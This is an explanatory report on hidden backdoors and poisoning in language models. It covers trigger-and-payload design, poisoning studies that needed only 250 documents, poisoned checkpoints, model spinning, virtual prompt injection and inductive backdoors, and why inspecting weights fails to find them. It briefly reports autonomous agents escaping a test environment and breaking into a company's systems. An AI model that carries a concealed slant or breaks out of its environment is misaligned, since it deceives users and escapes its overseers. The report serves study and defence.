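# Hidden Backdoors in Widely Used Language Models and the Limits of Inspecting Their Weights

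## What a backdoor in a language model is

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only under a particular condition, which researchers call the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a subject or a situation. Without it, the model answers much as any other model would. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, traces the idea of a backdoor to work on image classifiers that predates chatbots. Most of this literature uses "trojan" and "backdoor" interchangeably. The first paper on the subject showed that a simple visual mark could make a classifier misread a stop sign, even though the classifier did well on ordinary test pictures. In a language model, the payload can be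 a whole answer in fluent prose. One model can also underlie many products, whose users may never learn which model they are using.

### How a model comes by its behaviour

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses, in most of its work, a small open model that has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and splits one phrase of two words and a colon into four tokens.

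The weights are the numbers a model uses in that computation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as layers of connected nodes, where each weight is the strength of one connection. Large models have billions of weights, and no programmer chooses them. During training, the model makes a prediction, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times.

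Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples to prepare the model for a particular job or give it a certain manner. The model being fine-tuned is called the base model of the new one. Models can also be trained on ratings. People score the model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Automatic checks can replace the human raters where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics.

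Fine-tuning can change how a model answers without changing its original weights, by training a small set of added weights called an adapter. The best-known kind of adapter is LoRA.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, which customers use through a website or a programming interface. Developers seldom include the training data with the weights.

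The public uses a model as part of a larger system. The operator usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. Many operators also add retrieval, which fetches pages from the web or a private store and adds them to the model's input while it answers.

### Measuring a backdoor

Khilar gives a very simple example of a backdoor. A model answers questions about capital cities, and users often suggest an answer in the question. Normally the model gives the right city whatever the user suggested. When the trigger phrase is present, it agrees with the user even if the suggestion is wrong.

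The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the payload. In a working backdoor of this kind, it is close to 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly, about 0.88 for Khilar's models. A backdoor that lowered clean accuracy would be a poor one, because the model's owner would notice the drop.

A payload can be harmless, such as giving a wrong capital. The worrying kind is misaligned content, which is output that serves a hidden aim against the interests of the user or the organization that deployed the model.

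### A history tutor with one slanted subject

Suppose a company sells a history tutor to secondary schools. It built the tutor by downloading an open-weight model, fine-tuning it on lesson material, writing a system prompt and connecting a store of textbook pages. The tutor answers questions about the fall of Rome or the Black Death patiently and accurately. When a pupil asks about one particular twentieth-century war, the tone is the same, but the answer is biased towards one government. It says little about what that government did, gives the government's reasons at length and presents its critics as a fringe, though every sentence may be true.

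The war is the trigger and the slanted account is the payload. The payload counts as misaligned content because it serves somebody's hidden aim, and neither the pupils nor the company asked for it. If testers asked the tutor 200 questions about the war and 170 of the answers were slanted, the attack success rate would be 85%.

When the trigger is a subject rather than a secret password, pupils supply it themselves when they reach that chapter, so whoever planted the backdoor never has to touch the service again. The drawback is that a teacher who knows the war well may notice the slant. Routine checking is less likely to catch it. If the war accounts for one in 500 questions on the syllabus, a reviewer who draws 100 questions at random has about an 18% chance of drawing any about the war, and a single slanted answer looks much like an ordinary mistake.

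### Problems that look like a backdoor

A teacher who notices the slant can't yet conclude that the model has a backdoor, because the slant could have other causes. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an imaginary case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted entry in the retrieval store, instructions hidden in text that the assistant reads, a model update, or a weak check on the tool that executes transactions. Clients would see the same behaviour in each case. The tutoring company would have a similar list of possible causes to consider.

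The system prompt is the easiest cause to rule out. An instruction to go easy on one government would produce the same answers, but the company can read the instruction, and deleting it ends the behaviour. False pages in the retrieval store are nearly as easy to deal with. The model may be accurately repeating a doctored page, in which case removing the page removes the slant. The company can distinguish both causes from a fault in the weights by asking the model the same questions with no system prompt and no retrieved pages.

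Malware in a model file is also different from a backdoor in the weights. Microsoft, in a post about its research on detecting backdoors, points out that a language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and that an attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code attacks the computer and can run as soon as somebody loads the file. Conventional malware scanners look for such code, but a backdoor in the weights contains none. Reese and colleagues mention models in a public repository that executed malicious code and had no hidden trigger.

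Open bias is in the weights, but it shows up everywhere. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank it as the least concerning way to subvert a model, because an evaluator can expose it by asking repeatedly about politically sensitive topics. They add that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Open bias and a backdoor differ in degree, and the tutor is a borderline case. A slant confined to one war is harder to find than a slant on all politics, but easier to find than one triggered by an obscure phrase.

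A model can also acquire backdoor-like behavior by accident. Reese and colleagues found that models learn false shortcuts from ordinary training data, such as always associating cows with grass, and that outsiders can exploit some of these just as they would a planted trigger. They also had persistent trouble telling a backdoored classifier from a badly trained one. The tutor might be biased because most internet text about that war is biased, and nobody could tell from its answers alone whether the bias was intended.

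The related term "secret loyalty" concerns whom the behaviour serves. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* applies it to a model that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. A loyalty written into the developer's published rules is overt, so customers and governments can object to it. A secret loyalty is a backdoor in the strict sense only if a narrow trigger activates it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes this kind and another, in which the model would weigh every conversation for a chance to help its hidden principal.

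### Who would have the motive and the access

The attacker with the least access is an outsider who publishes text and hopes that a developer will collect it for pretraining. An activist, a terrorist group or a government office could do this. Banerjee and Aarne stress that the outsider has little control, because the text may not survive the developer's filters or may not have the intended effect. In one experiment, however, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

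A supplier is better placed to plant a backdoor. The tutoring company depends on whoever trained the base model, and perhaps also on a stranger who uploaded a modified copy, a firm that sold it lesson data or the maker of an adapter. Any of them might have a motive, such as a political sympathy or a paying client. Reese and colleagues regard this dependence as ordinary, since many organisations take models from vendors or public repositories with little or no view of the original training data.

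Insiders at the developer can access the private data used in fine-tuning, which outsiders mostly cannot. They might act out of ideology or a grievance, or because a foreign intelligence service recruited them. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, sabotaged model training by altering code. The alleged sabotage did not involve a backdoor, but it suggests that such an insider could be as junior as an intern.

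The developer's own leadership has the widest access. Senior executives can often override security controls and can explain unusual access as company business. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names company leaders and states as its main concerns for similar reasons. A state can also act through the other culprits, by publishing text, recruiting staff or pressuring a supplier. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers, deterred mainly by the diplomatic consequences of being discovered. They consider ordinary criminals unlikely, because theft and ransomware pay better. They also include an AI agent that has its own aims and tampers with the training of its successor, though they think current models probably cannot do this.

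These rankings are informed judgement, because very few real cases are on record. Reese and colleagues ran their programme's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on a widely deployed system. The same detectors struggle with large models, so that result is only mildly reassuring. Banerjee and Aarne count one real case, from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, which gave users a way around the safeguards of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

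### What each auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can question a model and read its answers. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity. Grey-box access falls between the two, and writers define it differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define it as access to a deployed system's prompts, logs and retrieval store, but not its weights. They think this is the most common kind of access in practice, and they warn that real access is often patchy.

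| Auditor | Can examine | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Weights, earlier versions, training data and records | A view of what happens in other firms' products |
| A company that downloaded the model, like the tutoring firm | Weights, its own fine-tuning data, system prompt, retrieved pages, logs | The original training data and records |
| A company that rents a closed model | System prompt, retrieved pages, logs | Weights and training data |
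| An outside regulator or researcher, for a closed model | Answers to its own questions | Everything else, unless the developer agrees |
| Teachers and pupils | The answers they happen to receive | Everything else |

The people at the bottom of the table still matter. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that users and outside researchers often encounter behaviour that never appears in a developer's controlled tests. For example, a history teacher may be the first person to hear what the tutor says about that war.

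Outside auditors of closed models get only the access the developer chooses to give. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that this is often no more than the ability to send queries. Access may stay limited even after a serious incident. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could strike non-public information from their report.

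### Holding the weights without knowing the behaviour

Unlike those investigators, the tutoring company has a complete copy of its model. The weights and the network's design together determine the probability of every possible next token for any input. If the slant remains in the bare model, it is stored entirely in the weights. But the company can have all the weights and still not know that the slant exists.

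Microsoft describes a backdoored model as having learned, in effect, a conditional instruction. In an ordinary program, a patient reader could find that instruction in a line of code. In a language model, it is stored in numerical weights that may also affect other behavior. An auditor who has the base model can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model. The difference, which Khilar writes as ΔW = W − W<sub>ref</sub>, is an exact record of what fine-tuning changed, but most of it concerns the ordinary task, and no label shows which changes belong to the backdoor.

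The company can instead run the model, but this only shows how it behaves on the inputs the company tries. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> four-token sequences. Testing a million per second would take roughly 185,000 years, and for a payload as subtle as the tutor's, someone would still have to recognise the slant in the output.

Deeper access does help. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but a team that could only send queries did not. The tutoring company downloaded only the weights, and the game does not show that those would have been enough without the training data.

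## How a backdoor can get into a model during its making

A backdoor could enter the history tutor through the web pages in its pretraining data, the developer's fine-tuning examples, the copy the tutoring company downloaded, or a later update. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the public data and outside models it relies on. An attacker needs very different access for each route, and researchers have tested some routes far more thoroughly than others.

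### Text on the public web

An outsider can get poisoned text into training data by publishing it online, since anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, post on Reddit or put up a website. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers use for training. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model, so an attacker could have poisoned up to 0.27% of that data through Wikipedia alone. Zhang and colleagues doubt that ordinary quality filters would remove all such text, and nobody can check trillions of tokens by hand.

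Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control some fixed percentage of the training data. This was reassuring for the largest models, because they train on the most text and an attacker would have to poison far more of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports experiments that contradict this assumption. The work was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI.

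The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

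Anthropic explains that the team chose gibberish as the payload partly because they could measure it in a pretrained model before any fine-tuning. They measured it using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size by the end of training.

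Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. The runs with half and double the usual text are even stronger evidence, because they change the amount of clean text but not the size of the model. In these runs too, the backdoor appeared after the model had seen roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

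It isn't clear why the number is so steady. Souly and colleagues suggest that extra clean text might dilute the poison, but larger models learn from fewer examples, so the two effects could offset. That can't be the whole explanation, since doubling the clean text for a model of fixed size made little difference.

### Why the count matters more than the percentage

If an attacker needed 0.1% of the training tokens, the share Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments, poisoning the 600-million-parameter model would take about 7,000 documents of the length used in the 2025 study. The 13-billion-parameter model would take about 155,000, and a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about six million. If 250 documents are enough in every case, a bigger training set offers no protection. It may even help the attacker, because a developer who collects text from more places gives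 outsiders more places to plant documents.

The 10-trillion-token case is an extrapolation, however. The largest model in the study was trained on 260 billion tokens, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern will hold as models grow. It is also unclear whether it holds for more complicated behaviour. Earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into computer code or bypass a model's safeguards than backdoors that produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues tried a second payload, in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model switched from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. But both payloads are crude. A slanted account of a war has to be fluent, relevant and mostly accurate, and the study doesn't report how many documents it would take to plant anything like that.

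Anthropic also gives a reason to consider the number less important. It argues that the main obstacle for attackers was always getting their text into the training set, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. This is a fair point about attackers with guaranteed inclusion, but most outsiders would have to publish many pages and hope that some got through. If a developer's filters kept one poisoned page in ten, the attacker would need to publish 2,500 pages instead of 250, which is still feasible for a small group. Under the old assumption, the attacker would need to publish 60 million pages instead of six million.

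### Whether the poison survives later training

Fine-tuning after pretraining could remove a backdoor that an outsider had planted. Souly and colleagues did not test their backdoors against realistic fine-tuning, but they found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had entered the data.

Zhang and colleagues had looked at the question a year earlier. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave the models standard fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety. They tried four payloads separately, and three of them survived:

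- The gibberish payload was the most durable. After fine-tuning, some models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger.
- A second payload made the model repeat the private instructions in its prompt. In models above 1 billion parameters, it leaked more than a well-known handwritten attack on clean models did.
- A third made the model favour one product over another, or a false fact over a true one. It had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor in the strict sense, and it could affect anyone who asked about the subject.
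- The payload that did not survive was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones.

The researchers suspect the last payload failed because the models were not capable enough to learn such a complicated pattern. The models had been trained on only about 5% of the text in a full OLMo training run.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), working partly through Anthropic's fellowship programme, have since tried a more demanding payload, a command of the attacker's choosing. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, again at 0.1%, and kept all the later training clean. The backdoor survived that training, and the 4-billion-parameter agent had an attack success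 rate of 92.7% with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another.

These figures are higher than they would be under the usual definition, because the team gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. A rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%. The researchers defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a command that takes over a computer, but less so for a slanted history tutor, whose influence depends on how many of its answers are slanted.

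On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the payload in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also did as well as clean models on standard tests, so the buyer could not have detected the backdoor with an ordinary test of ability. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter versions averaged 58.5% (poisoned) and 58.3% (clean).

Larger models were also more vulnerable. With the more effective trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Zhang and colleagues had found a clear increase with size for only one of their payloads, the one that leaked instructions. Models the public uses can be hundreds of times larger than any of these, and we can't infer much from either trend about what would happen at that scale.

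The smallest amounts of poison that had an effect are surprisingly similar across the three studies once they are converted into tokens.

| Study | Largest model | Payload | Smallest amount that worked | Fine-tuning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | Gibberish | 0.001% of the data, about 1 million tokens | Yes |
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | Gibberish | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | No |
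| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion parameters | Running a command | 0.0005% of the data, about 500,000 tokens | Yes |

The comparison is rough because the teams tested only a few widely spaced amounts, and the table's figure for Hu and colleagues is only the lowest rate they report at which the attack still sometimes worked. Even so, it suggests that the small number in the 2025 study was not peculiar to one experiment.

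### False medical statements in training data

Gibberish is easy to spot, so it is a poor stand-in for the history tutor's slant. A study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 used a closer match, text that is fluent but wrong. Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, generated medical misinformation with AI and added it to the Pile, a popular public training set. According to NYU Langone, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm from the resulting models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers.

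That is a modest effect, but the standard tests did not detect it. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers use to compare medical models. This was data poisoning without a backdoor, because the misinformation had no secret trigger. A specialist who asked about the right subject could have noticed the errors, but the benchmarks did not include such questions.

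The team also built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about a fifth of the answers it flagged were harmless. A tutoring company would find it hard to copy this approach because there is no comparable database of agreed facts about a disputed war, and a slanted account may contain no false statements.

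### Fine-tuning data and a contractor's update

Developers often check fine-tuning data by hand. To tamper with it, an attacker needs to be among the people who write, rate or sell the examples. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but that few researchers have studied how practical that would be.

Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning during fine-tuning, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. The backdoor was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The poisoned model still refused harmful requests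 when the trigger was absent, and its general abilities barely changed. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Alexander Wan and colleagues, in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make an older model treat chosen phrases as negative.

Compliance with harmful requests was the payload that did not survive in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The models and methods differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the general expectation that poison works better when it is added late, with less training after it. Adding it late requires access that an outsider does not have.

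A contractor who supplies a finished update has more freedom to plant a backdoor than one who supplies only training examples. Suppose the tutoring company hires a firm to adapt the tutor to a new syllabus, and the firm returns a new set of weights or an adapter. The firm could have trained the model on anything. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft investigation of coding agents, treats both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as ways to make an agent run malicious code.

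A security researcher poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). The Taiwanese outlet TechNews identifies the researcher as Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University (*AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026).

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by researchers who trained a few hundred backdoored models, argues that the quick fine-tuning common in backdoor research is unrealistic, and that a model attacked so naively would be unlikely to go into production. This objection is strongest for a large developer that tests each release at length. A small company that checks an update by asking it a few dozen history questions is easier to fool.

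### Modified copies on a public hub

The tutoring company's model could also have already contained a backdoor when the company first downloaded it. Hugging Face lets anyone with an account upload weights. An attacker can upload an altered copy of a model without access to the original developer, but has to persuade people to choose that copy.

Many people choose altered copies for ordinary reasons. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face in November 2026 with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has changed the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have had millions of downloads. They all differ from the originals by design, so a user who finds that the weights have changed learns nothing about whether the changes include a backdoor.

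The best-known demonstration of this route is *PoisonGPT*, from 2023, by Huynh and Hardouin of the French start-up Mithril Security. The paper describes a hypothetical school that wants a chatbot to teach history and downloads GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Huynh and Hardouin altered one fact in a copy of the model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon but answered other questions normally. They then uploaded the altered copy to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from EleutherAI's.

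The altered copy's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points on ToxiGen, but that standard test concerns hateful language, and nobody would expect a planted falsehood about the moon landing to affect it. The demonstration's creators were also promoting their own product for proving where a model came from. They conceded that the lookalike name was a weak trick, since only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to EleutherAI's real page. The demonstration does establish that an altered model could sit on a public hub and pass for the original in casual use. However, GPT-J-6B is a very old model, and a single wrong fact is much simpler than a consistent slant.

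Later researchers altered more facts at once. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, from 2024, reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to insert incorrect biomedical facts. The researchers checked this on a set of 1,025 such facts, and the model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that in November 2026 Microsoft researchers produced a backdoored agent by directly editing a very small part of a model's weights.

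### The developer's own staff

Employees who run the training can alter the data, the code or the finished weights. They could almost certainly plant a backdoor, because in most of the experiments above the researchers also controlled the whole training process and nobody was trying to stop them.

Those experiments leave out the rest of the company. An engineer could backdoor a private copy of a model in an afternoon, but the backdoor would do no harm until that copy, or the altered data used to train it, became part of the version the company releases. Colleagues compare candidate models, review code changes and run their own tests. How much harder this makes an attack depends on the company's internal controls, which outsiders know little about. If the reports about the ByteDance intern are right, such controls can fail.

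### Incidents outside the laboratory

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a backdoor that slants content in a widely used model. The closest case that Banerjee and Aarne count is DeepSeek R1, which shows that an outsider's text can get into a major developer's training data and affect the model. But the payload unlocked the model for people who knew the trigger and did not mislead anyone using the model normally.

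Other supposed incidents were not attacks on real users. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post by a security company, asserts that backdoored models have "already happened in the wild", citing PoisonGPT. PoisonGPT was more than a laboratory exercise, since it was on a public hub. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near-harm from AI, includes it. According to its entry, the model's page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not disclose that somebody had rigged the model. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril Security announced what it had done.

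False web pages have fooled live chatbots by a route other than pretraining. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a page of invented claims about which technology reporters were best at eating hot dogs. In less than 24 hours, Google's AI products and ChatGPT were repeating the claims, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. The chatbots had almost certainly looked the page up while answering, despite the post's title, because a single day is too short for the page to have gone through pretraining.

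The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because a case is confirmed only when somebody notices it and can trace it to the weights. To learn more without waiting for an attack, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers deliberately plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, in varying amounts, and check which ones remain in the finished model. This would replace extrapolation from small models with measurements on the kind of model that people actually use.

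## Backdoors that slant answers on a subject

The history tutor's backdoor is triggered by an ordinary subject and produces a fluent answer with the emphasis changed, whereas most of the experiments described so far paired an artificial trigger with a payload that anyone would notice, such as gibberish. Researchers have built backdoors like the tutor's since 2021, though mostly in models much smaller than the ones the public now uses.

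### Secret phrases and ordinary subjects

Someone has to get a secret phrase to the model, either by typing it or by hiding it in a web page or file the model will read. That person must stay involved after the developer releases the model, and may leave traces in the operator's logs.

When a backdoor's trigger is a subject, the attacker does not have to deliver it, because users raise the subject themselves. As Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, such a backdoor affects honest users, who far outnumber the bad actors who type in tricks to get round a model's safeguards. But testers also set it off whenever they ask about the subject, so the attacker has to rely on the payload being hard to recognise.

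Yan and colleagues concede that their attack is, strictly speaking, "targeted poisoning" and that they use the word backdoor loosely. As with other backdoors, though, the behaviour stays hidden until its condition is met.

### Spinning a summary

In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) started from the fact that many language tasks have more than one good answer. Two careful editors can summarise the same article differently and both be accurate. A backdoor can exploit this by making the model favour whichever acceptable summary suits the attacker. When only one answer is right, as in sorting reviews into positive and negative, the model has to make a mistake to serve the attacker's aim.

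This technique is called model spinning. In an older backdoor, the attacker chose the exact output in advance, so checking for the payload is trivial. In model spinning, the payload is a property of the output, defined by a function t*: Y → {0, 1}, where Y is the set of possible outputs and t* gives 1 if an output has the desired slant. When the trigger is present, the spun model has to produce output with that slant and still do its ordinary job. Measuring success takes a second model, such as one that rates how positive a text is.

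The main tests used a summariser with 140 million parameters and a set of BBC news articles. The trigger was a name in the article, so the attacker didn't need to write or alter the article.

| Model | Summaries rated positive | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.2% | 41.7 |
| Spun, name absent | 40.3% | 41.9 |
| Spun, name present | 65.3% | 40.2 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many single words a summary shares with one written by a person. A loss of 1.5 points would give a company little reason to investigate, and a slant may not lower the score at all. For one article about an escaped lion, the original model's summary scored 47.6, while the spun model's, which called the animal "a badass lion", scored 48.5.

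The effect was uneven. On articles from 38 news publishers, the positive share rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%. The backdoor harmed translation more than summarising. In German-to-English translation, the standard accuracy score fell from 39.4 to 32.1, probably because changing one word in a short text can change its meaning. Some articles were so negative that no summary could be both coherent and positive.

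When the researchers fine-tuned a spun summariser on clean articles, as a customer might, the slant shrank from a gain of 24 percentage points to less than four. This is mildly reassuring for the tutoring company, but the clean articles trained the model in the same task that the attacker had tampered with. Lesson material that hardly touched on the war might remove less of the slant.

### An instruction nobody typed

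Yan and colleagues moved the idea to chatbots that follow instructions. Let X<sub>t</sub> be the set of all questions on the chosen subject, and let p be a hidden instruction, such as one to describe a politician negatively. The backdoored model M then behaves as follows:

- If a question x is in X<sub>t</sub>, M answers as though it had received x followed by p.
- Otherwise, M answers x alone.

They call p a virtual prompt because no one types it. It works like a system prompt that applies to one subject and the operator cannot read or delete.

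They tested it on Alpaca, an early open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, using 200 questions on each of three subjects. One AI model judged whether each answer was negative, and another rated its quality from 1 to 10. Each pair of figures in the table gives the clean model's result first, then the backdoored model's.

| Subject | Negative answers | Quality on the subject | Quality on general tasks |
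|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% → 44.5% | 7.3 → 5.3 | 5.1 → 5.0 |
| OpenAI | 6% → 72% | 7.0 → 4.4 | 5.1 → 5.0 |
| Abortion | 10% → 32% | 7.4 → 6.4 | 5.1 → 5.2 |

These rates understate the backdoor's strength, because some questions, such as which president Biden served under as vice president, left no room for a slanted answer. The backdoor also worked better than openly giving the clean model the same instruction to be more negative, which produced negative answers only 11%, 21% and 25.5% of the time on the three subjects.

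Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest subject to shift toward negative answers because the model had already read so much about it. But when they steered the model toward positive answers, abortion had the largest shift of the three subjects, from 35.5% positive to 73%, which complicates that explanation. Positive answers about Biden and OpenAI had less room to increase, since the clean model already gave them more than 80% of the time.

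General tests would not have revealed the backdoor. Answer quality did fall on the affected subject, but it fell about as much when a much stronger model was openly told to criticise Biden, so the loss seems to come from the slant itself. Praise lowered quality less than criticism did, and the positive slant on abortion lowered it by only 0.7 points. A tutor that goes easy on a government is closer to praising it than criticising it, so a quality check might miss the slant even if the tester asked about the right war. Yan and colleagues also read the answers and found the bias hard to spot without consulting other sources.

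Souly and colleagues left open how much poisoned text it would take to slant a model's answers on a subject, but a small amount can be enough in fine-tuning. When 52 of about 52,000 training examples were poisoned, 40% of Alpaca's answers about Biden were negative. However, this result comes from one old model, and a filter that scored the quality of each training example removed most of the poisoned ones because their slanted answers fitted the questions badly.

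### When narrow training spreads

That filter worked because the individual examples were visibly flawed. Later research has shown that training can change a model in ways that no single example reveals.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to put security flaws into code without telling the user. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, its answers were misaligned on many subjects. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, the models in this research endorsed violence and said that AIs should enslave humans.

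The training examples in that experiment were harmful in themselves, but *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a 2025 paper by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, used harmless ones. Schneier reproduces its abstract in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026). A model fine-tuned on outdated bird names behaved as if it were the 19th century, citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, a model fine-tuned on individually harmless biographical facts adopted the persona of Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

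The paper also introduced inductive backdoors, in which a model learns both the trigger and the payload by generalising instead of memorising. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model took on the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film, the opposite of what it had been trained to do. Presumably it had learned the link between 1984 and those goals from text about the films in its earlier training data.

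A filter for bad training examples checks for harmful statements, slanted answers or recurring suspicious phrases. Banerjee and Aarne note that with an inductive backdoor, neither the trigger nor the behaviour has to appear in the training data. To catch such a backdoor, a filter would have to predict what a model will infer from the whole dataset. They also cite a separate attack, Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

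Attackers also face the problem that a trained slant can spread unpredictably to other subjects. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical attacker who trains a model to nudge conversations about Korea towards North Korea's view. The model might learn to support authoritarian governments everywhere, which would expose the manipulation. Similarly, an AI tutor trained to excuse one government's conduct in one war might start excusing other governments in other wars.

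Researchers are beginning to measure how far such traits spread. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven from one question to the next. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular pattern behind it. They compared how often a trait appeared in the domain where they had trained it with how often it appeared elsewhere. They put both rates on the probit scale, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. On that scale, the points fell close to a straight line:

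probit(rate elsewhere) ≈ a + b × probit(rate in the trained domain)

Models of different families and sizes showed roughly the same linear relationship between how well they learned the trait and how far it spread. Most changes to the training only moved a model along this line, so the trait spread less mainly when the model had learned it less well. But some changes altered the slope, so an attacker can change how far the trait spreads for a given level of learning.

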